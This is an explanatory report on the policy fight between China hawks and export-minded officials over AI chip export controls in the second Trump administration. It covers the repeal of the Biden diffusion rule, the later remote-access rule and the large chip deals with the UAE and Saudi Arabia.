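# China Hawks and AI Chip Export Deals in the Second Trump Administration

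## The two sides and what they disagreed about

AI chips are processors that perform the huge numbers of parallel calculations that artificial intelligence models need. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading ones. Since October 2022 the US government has limited their sale to China through export controls, which are rules that ban the sale of certain goods and technology abroad or require a licence for it. In 2025 the second Trump administration loosened that policy. It dropped a Biden-era rule on chip exports worldwide, agreed large chip deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China in return for a share of the revenue.

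Many of the people who had written or supported the controls objected. "China hawk" here means someone who wants tighter limits on China's access to American AI technology. The officials who opposed the hawks favoured wide sales of American chips, often through negotiated deals. They are called "export dealmakers" here, though they did not use the name themselves. The best known of them, the White House adviser David Sacks, said he was a China hawk too.

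### Chips and the controls on them

Developers use AI chips for training and inference. Training builds a model from data and can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, so demand for it grows with the number of users. In a September 2025 interview with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the investor Brad Gerstner said inference made up over 40% of the company's revenue, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025). A country short of chips has to train fewer or smaller models, or serve fewer people with the models it has.

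The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls and decides on licences together with other departments. It sorts chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs about 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992, just over the main threshold of 4,800. It performs twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, so the score is the same. Its successor, the H100, scores about 15,800. TPP does not measure memory, which matters a great deal for inference.

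The controls began with Huawei, the Chinese electronics firm. In 2019 the first Trump administration put it on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which nobody may sell American technology without a licence. This hurt Huawei less than officials had hoped, because suppliers could ship from outside the United States. In 2020 the administration extended the restrictions to foreign-made goods that depend on American tools or know-how. The business magazine The Wire China interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials for a history of the controls. It found that Biden's staff adopted this legal tool and applied it to China as a whole. In August 2022 they told Nvidia privately that it would need licences to sell its A100 and H100 chips there. The general rules followed on October 7, with a presumption that BIS would refuse licences.

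Those rules covered a chip only if it both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, which kept the same calculating speed but had slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, which brought both chips under the ban. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,400 and needed no licence. In December 2024 BIS restricted the fast memory used in AI chips. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, it issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or diffusion rule, which set licensing terms for AI chips worldwide.

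Officials had already disagreed under Biden about how to weigh chip sales against security. The Wire China reported that in the 2023 review, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip close to the A800, but the White House and three other agencies rejected the idea. Raimondo later called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand".

### Who was on each side

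Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-founded Craft Ventures, advised the White House on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025 to March 2026. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, worked under him as senior policy adviser on AI until June 2026. Howard Lutnick, previously head of the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald, became Commerce Secretary in February 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, a trade lawyer, took over BIS as under secretary the following month.

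Kessler's bureau, BIS, was formally in charge of chip policy, but a former State Department official told The Wire China that decisions had moved to a few people in the White House and the Commerce Department, chiefly Lutnick and Sacks. Three people said that Kessler had limited access to Lutnick. BIS had also lost at least 30% of the staff who worked on export policy and licences, and tens of thousands of applications were pending. Some of the delays and gaps in 2025 were therefore probably not deliberate choices by either side.

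The hawks were mostly outside the executive branch. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, chairs the China program at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Truthdig's *Trump vs. His China Hawks* reported that he has called Trump's second-term decisions on China "baffling" and argued that they put Beijing in a "sweet spot". Liza Tobin, who worked on China at the National Security Council under both Trump and Biden, had joined the consultancy Garnaut Global. Saif Khan, who helped design Biden's controls, and Chris McGuire, who left the State Department in the summer of 2025, argued for keeping those controls.

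Analysts at the same think tank can disagree about the controls, so the analyst's name is a better guide to their position than the institution's. Samuel Hammond of the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation published a report on chip smuggling in March 2025. Within an hour, Nvidia asked to meet him. It told him there was no evidence of diversion, the illegal transfer of controlled chips from an approved buyer or country to a forbidden one. Hammond thought one would have to be "totally uninformed" to believe that. Dean Ball, who joined the same foundation after helping to write Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, thinks the military case for the controls is "a nice lie" that people in Washington tell themselves, and that the controls are really about economic competition.

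In Congress, the main hawkish body was the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, has chaired since April 2024. In January 2025 it backed a strong worldwide licensing system for AI chips, the kind that Sacks would soon attack. Smith (2025) judged in *Trump is poised to end Washington's Decade of the China Hawks* that the committee had faded since its first chairman, Mike Gallagher, retired in 2024.

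Huang reaches the same conclusions as the dealmakers, but he has a financial interest in the outcome. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21% in 2022 to 13% in 2024, though revenue from China almost tripled in dollar terms. By October 2025 he was saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had gone from 95% to zero, and that he could not imagine a policymaker thinking this was a good idea (Ma, 2025, *Nvidia went from 95% market share in China to 0%*). In the interview with Gerstner, he said that people wore the label "China hawk" like a badge of honour when it was "a badge of shame", and the magazine Domino Theory replied angrily.

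### Deny the chips, or set the standard

The hawks wanted to deny China computing power. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had made the official case in September 2022, when he said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The hawks argued that China had engineers and ambitions but could not yet make enough advanced chips, so the shortage held back its AI and each chip sold to it eased that shortage. Tobin complained that the H20 gave China a bridge from its present constraints to its long-term goal of making everything itself.

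The dealmakers wanted American technology to become the world's standard. They spoke of a "stack", meaning chips, the models that run on them, and the applications that use the models. Sacks said the United States will have won if the American stack has 80% of the world market in five years, and lost if Huawei's chips and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek have 80%. He thinks the United States did lose in this way with 5G mobile networks. On this view, refusing to sell is a risk because a country that is refused turns to China.

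Sacks gave that test in a Bloomberg Television interview on October 6, 2025. The day before, Bloomberg's *China Hawks Grow Queasy Over Trump's Push for Deals With Beijing* (2025) had reported that advocates of a tougher policy feared losing influence inside the administration as the technology industry gained it. "I consider myself to be a China hawk," Sacks replied, according to Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025). "I want the US to win this AI race."

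By the definition used here, he was not a China hawk, since he defended sales that the hawks wanted to stop. By his own definition, wanting America to win, almost everyone in Washington would be one. Still, his claim had some substance. In the same interview, which is on Dailymotion with a transcript, he said there was a "pretty strong argument" against selling China the latest chips, and he had told CNBC much the same in July. He also accepted that the government should stop smuggling. He and the hawks agreed that China was the rival and should not get the very best hardware, but they disagreed about how much less advanced a chip had to be before it could be sold there, and about how to treat third countries.

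The two sides therefore disagreed partly over means, but they also measured success differently. An Nvidia chip sold in Shanghai adds to both America's market share and China's computing power, so one side counts it as a gain and the other as a loss. Krishnan told an audience in September 2025 that "the metric is market share". At the same event, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that the policy could fail by that measure, because American chips, even older ones, help Chinese companies improve their models, which then compete with American models for users. Krishnan answered that the sales take revenue from Huawei and slow it down. Both effects could be real, and nobody at the event estimated the size of either.

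Some of the disagreement was about facts. Michael Horowitz, a former Biden defence official who worked on the diffusion rule, told The Wire China that having more American chips in the world makes it more likely that some will reach China illegally, while tighter limits might leave more room for Chinese sellers. The size of that opening depends on how many chips China can make, and the dealmakers contradicted one another on this. Lutnick told lawmakers in June 2025 that China would produce only around 200,000 advanced chips that year, far short of its own demand. Two months later Sacks criticised Biden's rules for assuming that China could not make enough to export. If Lutnick's figure was right, Huawei could not have filled many foreign orders in 2025, and the case for rushing to sell before it could was weaker than Sacks suggested.

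### Why the hawks had less influence than in the first term

In Trump's first term, China hawks held senior national security posts. *Trump's disappearing China hawks*, an article published as Trump travelled to Beijing in May 2026, lists the national security advisers H.R. McMaster and John Bolton and the CIA director Mike Pompeo. It names Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Vice President JD Vance and Sacks as their replacements.

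The National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defence policy among the departments, mattered most for chip policy. Its technology directorate had led the work on Biden's chip export controls. At the start of 2025, David Feith became the NSC's senior director for technology and national security. He had been a State Department official in Trump's first term, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has listed him as an adjunct senior fellow. Trump dismissed him and several colleagues in early April.

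The reported causes of the firings are unrelated to chips. On April 2 the far-right activist Laura Loomer met Trump in the Oval Office and urged him to remove staff she considered disloyal. *Trump fires NSC officials day after far-right activist Laura Loomer raises concerns* (Lee, Madhani and Miller, 2025) describes her role and Trump's explanation that he was always letting people go, including those who "may have loyalties to somebody else". Two sources in Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *White House national security officials fired, sources say, in Trump's first purge* (2025) said that some of the dismissals came before the meeting. Jewish Insider's *Top NSC staffers forced out after Trump meeting with Laura Loomer* (2025) also reports that Mike Waltz, then national security adviser, had annoyed senior officials by trying to bypass the White House personnel office when hiring. After he accidentally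 added a journalist to a group chat about strikes in Yemen, he could not protect his staff.

Ideology played some part, since Loomer objected to "neocons", a word for the more hawkish Republicans. But that argument was about loyalty and the use of force abroad. The timing is also evidence against a plot over chips, because the administration restricted the H20 later in April and did not reverse that decision until July.

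The dismissals still mattered for chip policy. Trump removed Waltz on May 1 and gave his duties to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. According to Curlee (2026), in *The Purge*, Waltz's deputy Alex Wong, another hawk, left with him, though Wong's position was still unclear in press reports later that month. A much larger cut came on May 23. Ivan Kanapathy, the senior director for Asia, kept his job but lost his entire staff, including the China team, as Taipei Times (2025) reported from the Financial Times. The White House also closed Feith's old directorate and replaced it with a supply chain team. Curlee, a career official who lost her own NSC post in April and is not a neutral witness, counts fewer than 50 policy experts left by June, compared with 186 at the end of Biden's term. She writes that regular meetings between departments at the assistant secretary level never resumed. A hawk at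 the Pentagon or the State Department could have used those meetings to slow a chip sale.

Other hawks who had gone into government did little better. Feith moved to the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, as a senior fellow. In February 2025, Trump chose Landon Heid, from the staff of the House China committee, for the BIS post that oversees export controls. Heid told senators in April that he wanted a "continuous battle every single day" to keep restricted technology from China. Trump had withdrawn the nomination by mid-September, and the White House gave no explanation to Freifeld of Reuters, who reported the withdrawal. Elbridge Colby, co-founder of a think tank called the Marathon Initiative, became under secretary of defense and stayed. In April 2026, Politico reported that officials had orders not to upset Beijing before Trump's visit, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent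 and deputy chief of staff Stephen Miller were enforcing them (quoted in Drezner 2026, *Fear and Loathing Among the China Hawks*).

Accounts differ on how much of this was due to staffing and how much to Trump himself. Some of the officials who spoke to The Wire China blamed the loss of experts, saying that without them policy followed the president's whims and Huang could take his case straight to him. Dan Blumenthal, a defence official under George W. Bush, thinks the president himself is "the key dove". Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute told The Wire China in April 2026 that Trump wants from China "what he's always wanted", a trade deal. If Sobolik is right, Trump's wishes had changed less than his staff had, which suggests that the loss of that staff was important.

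China's leverage had changed too. At the end of September 2025, the administration announced a wider trade blacklist that would have covered more than 20,000 Chinese companies. Beijing responded in October with controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need, and Washington dropped the plan. A fully staffed NSC would have faced the same threat. Trump still took a hard line on tariffs. The average US tariff on Chinese goods was 31.6% in February 2026, almost three times its level when he took office.

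Sacks and Krishnan both left in 2026, but neither departure was a victory for the hawks. Sacks announced his on March 26. He had been a special government employee, which limited him to 130 days of work in twelve months, and he told Bloomberg that he had used up his time, according to Bose of Reuters. He remained an outside adviser as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Krishnan said on June 6 that he would leave at the end of the month but gave no reason, according to Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026). Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* found that June that influence was passing to Lutnick and Bessent, among others, while Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council continued Sacks's and Krishnan's work inside the White House. On October 4, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a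 former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, received Sacks's old title of AI czar.

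## The repeal of the Biden rule on worldwide chip exports

The diffusion rule extended American licensing requirements for AI chip exports, which had applied to China and a limited number of other countries, to the whole world. BIS published it on January 15, 2025, and gave exporters until May 15 to comply, so the new administration had almost four months to decide what to do. On May 13 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The formal repeal came eighteen months later, in a new rule that restored some of the limits.

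### How the rule worked

In the text of the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS argued that advanced models could help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It said the models could also bring large economic and social benefits if vetted organisations ran them under secure conditions. BIS therefore wanted chips to spread, but it also wanted some control over who held them and how many.

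The rule put countries into three groups. A small group of close allies, such as Britain and Japan, could buy chips with few limits. China and 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, together with Macau, stayed shut out. Every other country, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, fell into the middle group. In the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, Gayed (2026) counts more than 120 countries in this group.

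Each country in the middle group had a limit on the computing power it could buy, counted in TPP. The limit was 790 million, according to the law firm summary *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by Perkins Coie. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the number of H100s a country could buy was:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000

The Biden White House gave the same figure of 50,000 advanced chips per country in its fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Because the limit counted computing power rather than chips, a country could have bought about 158,000 chips if it bought only the older A100, which has a TPP of 4,992, but fewer than 50,000 if it bought only chips faster than the H100. Governments could double their limit, to roughly 100,000 H100s, by signing an agreement to align their export controls,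 clean energy and technology security with American policy.

The White House said the limit left enough chips for foreign governments, healthcare providers and local businesses. That seems fair for most of the countries it covered. But training one large model can use tens of thousands of chips, so a country that wanted several AI companies of its own would have run out quickly.

Much of the rule's design depended on an exemption from the country limit for companies that BIS had vetted. A company approved as a "validated end user" no longer needed a licence for each shipment. Companies from the United States and its close allies could apply for a universal authorisation. Companies from anywhere outside the embargoed group could apply for a national one, which came with its own allowance in the host country. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*,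 chips sent to either kind of company did not count against the country's limit. The 50,000 cap therefore applied only to sales to unvetted buyers. Gayed points out that American cloud companies still faced ceilings on how much of their computing power they could place outside the allied countries.

In return, a vetted company had to accept strict security conditions. It had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its more sensitive unclassified data, and satisfy BIS about its owners, staff, suppliers and defences against attacks on AI systems. Some of these conditions did not apply until January 2026.

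The last part of the rule covered model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model, so controls on chips do little good if the weights leak. BIS required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, but did not restrict published weights. Exporters also had to treat certain training runs as a warning sign of diversion and check whether the finished weights could lawfully go where the customer wanted them.

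*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described the Biden rule as perhaps the most ambitious "technological statecraft in modern history". Earlier controls had targeted China and a few other countries. The new rule also limited how many chips friendly countries could have and specified how they had to guard them.

### The announcement of May 2025

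In its press release, BIS called the Biden rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It said the rule would harm American innovation, impose burdensome requirements on companies, and damage relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Kessler, the head of BIS, told his staff not to enforce the rule, and the bureau promised a replacement.

Sacks argued in Riyadh that the rule restricted the spread of American technology around the world. Within days the administration announced chip agreements with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Sacks's description of the rule was accurate for an unvetted buyer in a middle-group country that had used up its allowance, but less so for allies and vetted companies, since BIS had created exemptions to speed up sales to them. He and the rule's designers both said they wanted American chips in foreign data centres, but the designers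 thought buyers would accept security conditions to get them, while Sacks thought the conditions would deter buyers.

BIS issued three guidance documents the same day. One warned American and foreign companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate US export controls, because Huawei had allegedly broken those controls to make them. Another listed good practices for detecting chip diversion. Kharon, which researches sanctions and trade risks, concluded from the documents that the administration was focusing chip controls more narrowly on China rather than abandoning them.

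The remaining document concerned chips used to train AI models. The law firm Reed Smith, in *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), presented it as a warning that BIS's catch-all controls could apply to such training. Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), read it as permission for Americans to help train Chinese models, something Biden had restricted. Reed Smith's reading looks closer to what BIS intended. But a warning that some training needs a licence suggests that other training does not, which may be what worried Burnham.

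### Hawks and the rule

In *Trump Administration Discards Proposed Framework for Preventing Diversion of AI Tech* (2025), a brief for FDD, Matt Pottinger's think tank, Burnham thought the rule was too rigid and would have held back allies and partners trying to build their own AI industries. He also thought it would probably have made "significant progress" in keeping leading AI technology from China. His main complaint was that the administration had dropped the rule without a clear alternative, which left China free to use the gaps in the older controls.

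Burnham wanted a replacement that would let a country buy unlimited chips if it screened foreign investment, matched American export controls and protected its research. The House China committee, by contrast, had backed worldwide licensing. Hawks could therefore agree that chips were reaching China through third countries and still disagree about whether to limit how many a friendly country could buy.

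Opponents of the rule in the chip industry argued that a country that reached its cap would simply buy from Huawei. Kessler's estimate of Huawei's output does not support this argument for 2025. He told Congress that June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Even if each chip had matched an H100 and China had exported them all, they would have filled the caps of only four countries. China was short of chips itself and had little reason to export them. Foreign buyers also had easier options than Huawei, such as renting from a vetted American cloud company or asking their government to sign an agreement with Washington.

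The argument is stronger for later years. Data centres take years to plan, and BIS had declined to say what future country limits would be, on the grounds that technology and security needs were changing. A government that did not know how many Nvidia chips it would be allowed in 2028 had a reason to keep a second supplier interested. Gayed, who favours deregulation, goes further, writing that the rule drove allied governments to negotiate with suppliers outside the United States. That may be so, but governments can negotiate with other suppliers to put pressure on Washington without buying from them. BIS never enforced the caps, so there are no sales figures to show whether the caps would have led governments to buy elsewhere.

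The administration's own policy also weakens the claim. On the day it dropped the rule, BIS publicly warned that using Ascend chips was legally risky. If buyers took that warning seriously, they were less likely to switch to Huawei, with or without a cap.

### Eighteen months on the books

Because a press release cannot repeal a regulation, the diffusion rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until BIS published a further rule rescinding it. Even the announcement was unclear about whether the rescission had taken effect. The web version said that Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while a PDF dated one day earlier said that Commerce had "initiated" one.

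In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release was itself a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress then has 60 days to use a special procedure to reject it. Commerce had not sent Congress the press release, and told GAO that it only marked the start of a process and described how the department would use its enforcement discretion.

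GAO published its decision, B-337935, on May 12, 2026, almost exactly a year after the announcement. The press release had combined the planned repeal with the order not to enforce the rule, but GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) treats them separately. The planned repeal was not yet a final action, so Congress had nothing to review. The order was final. It applied to every exporter and had no end date, and Commerce had not tied it to any draft or request for comments. GAO also cited Commerce's statement that not enforcing the rule would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that non-enforcement was a matter of internal procedure.

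GAO therefore held that Commerce should have submitted the press release to Congress. It ruled only on procedure and took no view on whether the diffusion rule was good policy. The decision did not lead BIS to start enforcing the rule. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) reports that when BIS repealed the rule in November, the agency said it had never enforced it.

Commerce had meanwhile tried to write a replacement. On February 26, 2026, BIS sent the White House budget office a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" for review by other departments. The government's published agenda had described the project as a partial repeal followed by a "more streamlined framework", according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) from Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal rulemaking. The draft seems to have been stricter. Bloomberg Government's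 *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that it would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world.

BIS withdrew the draft on March 13, after about two weeks. An administration official said the discussions had been preliminary. Yet only ten months after condemning a worldwide licensing system, the bureau had sent another one for review, so at least some officials had concluded they needed to know where the chips were going. The draft may not have contained Biden's country caps, and a permit that BIS grants readily is a much lighter burden than a quota.

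The long delay also caused practical trouble. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China had needed a licence for advanced chips even when they bought them for use in another country. The diffusion rule had moved that requirement to a different part of the regulations, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the requirement still applied. BIS had to issue guidance in May 2026 to confirm that it did, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Some companies had been unsure for a year about a basic control on China that neither hawks nor dealmakers had proposed to drop.

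### The rule of November 2026

The formal repeal took effect on November 19, 2026, when BIS published an interim final rule at 91 FR 74970 in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. An interim final rule binds companies at once, and the agency takes comments afterwards. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that BIS removed most of the diffusion rule. The agency removed the country limits, the company authorisations for data centres and the controls on model weights. Gayed writes that BIS rescinded the entire rule, but BIS kept a licence exemption related to chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

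Most of the new rule is about remote access, the use of chips over the internet by a customer in another country. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them from a data centre in, say, Malaysia, without the data centre breaking any American rule, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

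BIS closed part of this gap by restricting the sale of chips rather than their rental. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or another embargoed country. A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese. The 12 million TPP threshold equals about 760 H100s, or 1.5% of what the diffusion rule would have allowed a whole country. Small customers can still rent chips, but a Chinese developer will need far more than 760 to train a leading model abroad.

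Morrison Foerster describes how BIS tried to stop companies from evading the threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a large Chinese customer between several sites. The control also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer after buying the chips. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. The control depends largely on what a seller "knows", so a Chinese customer that hides its ownership well may still avoid it.

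The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Lutnick had determined that these five countries carried a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS also restored the licence requirements that had covered other groups of countries before the diffusion rule. These include the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, so Gulf buyers still need licences after the repeal.

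Under the diffusion rule, all five countries would have needed licences from May 2025. BIS's finding about them gives some support to Burnham's warning that China would exploit the gaps if nothing replaced the rule, though it does not show how many chips were diverted in the meantime. The new rule restricts Chinese companies' remote access more tightly than Biden's did, but it is much looser for everyone else because most countries now face no cap. This is close to what the dealmakers asked for in 2025, which was for controls to target China and leave friendly buyers alone.

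The hawks were also pleased. Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step" in the committee's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule's timing may have helped its reception. Johnson notes that it appeared days after Jensen Huang stepped down from Nvidia amid a scandal involving a Chinese customer.

BIS seemed to distance itself from the rule. BIS (2026) announced that it had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and did not mention that the document also repealed the diffusion rule. BIS did not explain why it took the unusual step of telling the public that others wrote its regulation, but the statement fits reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had gained influence over AI policy after Sacks left. It also suggests that the NSC, which had lost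 its technology directorate in 2025, had recovered some of its role in chip policy.

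## The chip deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates in the same week that BIS dropped the diffusion rule. During the trip, American companies and their Saudi and Emirati partners announced some of the largest AI projects outside the United States. The governments published few terms, and the best-known figure, 500,000 chips a year for the Emirates, came from press reports.

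### What the governments and companies announced

On May 15, 2025, Trump and the Emirati president unveiled plans in Abu Dhabi for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus, with a capacity roughly equal to the output of five large nuclear reactors. Under the terms in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42, the Emirates' leading AI company, would build the campus on a ten-square-mile site and operate it with American companies. Only large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers could use its computing power. The Emirates promised strict measures against diversion, and both governments said they would improve checks on customers' identities. Commerce did not say how many chips were involved.

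Under the reported terms, the United States would let the Emirates buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating on the campus, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*. The finished campus could hold up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, or five years' supply at that rate.

The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt project that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The companies planned to open 200 megawatts in 2026. They did not say how many chips that meant, but The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* cites an estimate from the analyst firm TrendForce that a rack of 72 GB300 chips, the model chosen for the site, uses about 140 kilowatts. The first stage could therefore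 run about:

200,000 ÷ 140 × 72 ≈ 103,000 chips

The Saudi announcements were mostly agreements between companies. Humain, a new AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, would receive 18,000 advanced Nvidia chips for a 500-megawatt data centre. It also announced a $10 billion partnership with AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, and an investment of more than $5 billion with Amazon. A Commerce official told Axios that any such deal still needed the department's approval (*Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*). At TrendForce's rate, the first Nvidia order would use only about 35 megawatts, or 7% of the data centre's planned power.

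The reported Emirati volume far exceeded the diffusion rule's cap of about 50,000 H100s per country through the end of 2027. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the cap would have allowed about 22,000 of them. G42's share alone, 100,000 a year, would have been more than four times that.

But the cap did not apply to American cloud companies that BIS had authorised, and they were to receive the other 400,000 chips. Each could have placed up to 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-group country. To place 400,000 chips there within that limit, the companies would have needed a combined total of about 5.7 million comparable chips worldwide. Biden's rule could therefore have allowed a large American presence in Abu Dhabi, though probably not one that grew this fast. It would have been much stricter with G42, which would have needed its own authorisation to exceed the country cap.

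### The objections and the replies

Many hawks worried first that the chips would be diverted to China, which has close trade ties with the Emirates. Sacks replied that the equipment was too big to smuggle easily. In June 2025 he told a conference in Washington that critics talked as if the chips could leave in a briefcase, but that they came in racks eight feet tall and weighing two tons. He said an inspector could visit the data centre and count them.

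That is a good answer for a few large sites, since even 500,000 chips, at 72 to a rack, would fill only about 7,000 racks. But Matthew Eitel of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) described the agency responsible for counting them as understaffed, underfunded and poorly equipped. The hardware's bulk may not deter everyone, either. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, over the alleged diversion of Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

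Counting racks also doesn't stop Chinese companies from remotely renting chips that never leave Abu Dhabi. *Trump’s AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, says there was already "ample evidence" of Chinese firms using shell companies to reach American chips through cloud providers in Southeast Asia. Sacks's claim that American cloud companies would own and run the vast majority of the computing power addresses this concern, because those companies have more experience with export rules than a new Gulf operator and more to lose from breaking them.

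American ownership alone did not keep Chinese customers out, because renting chips to a Chinese company was generally legal until BIS issued its remote-access rule in November 2026. Keeping them out depended on the customer checks in the Emirati agreement and the conditions in each licence. Just Security noted soon after the tour that nobody outside the talks knew who would be able to use the data centres remotely, or what penalties Washington could impose for violations.

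G42's history made the hawks more suspicious. Huawei was an important supplier to G42 until 2024, when the US government made G42 give up its Chinese hardware as a condition of an investment from Microsoft. According to CEPA, G42 also had to cut ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the Emirates' national security adviser and the president's brother, so the company's loyalties are hard to separate from the state's.

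Sacks's point about American operators only partly answers this objection, because it does not cover the fifth of the chips meant for G42. The Emirates replied more directly by agreeing to cut their AI ties with China in return for American technology. "We are not hedging," their ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, said a year later. Jimmy Goodrich, a senior adviser to the research organisation RAND, had told Axios that the Gulf states would always hedge between the two powers. Inspectors can look for Huawei equipment but would find it harder to tell whether G42's staff still share knowledge with former Chinese partners. Washington's best protection is probably that the chips arrive over several years, so it can stop later shipments if the Emirates break their word.

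The remaining objection was about where the computing power would be. An unnamed administration official said that the world's most powerful AI training site in 2029 might be in the Emirates rather than the United States. Goodrich asked "how much control do you have" if the servers are in the desert thousands of miles away. Senate Democrats argued that the sales would take scarce chips from American developers. Just Security argued that companies that can build in the Gulf have less reason to press for faster permits and more electricity at home.

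Sacks said the Emirates would have to fund data centres in the United States "at least as large and powerful" as those in the Emirates. At most half of the two countries' new capacity would then be in the Gulf. This addresses the complaint that America would lose investment, but not Goodrich's question about control, because a data centre in Texas does not make one in Abu Dhabi any safer from seizure or attack. It may also worsen the chip shortage, since both sites need chips. Fortune (2025) reported that the Emirates' access to chips was tied to a pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects, while their annual economic output was about $540 billion. Meeting that pledge over its ten years would take about a quarter of their output each year, which is hard to believe.

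Sacks and his allies also argued, as opponents of the diffusion rule had, that buyers who were refused American chips would turn to Huawei. This argument does not answer the security objections, and Huawei was unlikely to fill orders on the Gulf's scale. Just Security cited projections that Huawei's Chinese manufacturer would make about 400,000 AI chips in 2025, mostly of an older design. That is double the ceiling Kessler gave Congress but less than the Emirates' reported annual allowance, and Nvidia's chips were much faster. Huawei's first announced deployment abroad, in Malaysia, was for 3,000 chips.

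G42's behaviour also suggests that Washington had room to bargain. The company had already given up Huawei hardware to get American technology, under an administration that was much stricter about chips. In 2025 the Huawei argument supported selling to the Gulf eventually more than it supported accepting loose terms immediately.

### The response in Congress

On the day Trump unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus, members of the House China committee introduced the Chip Security Act, with support from both parties. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location checks on advanced AI chips, and it would make chipmakers report any diversion they learned of.

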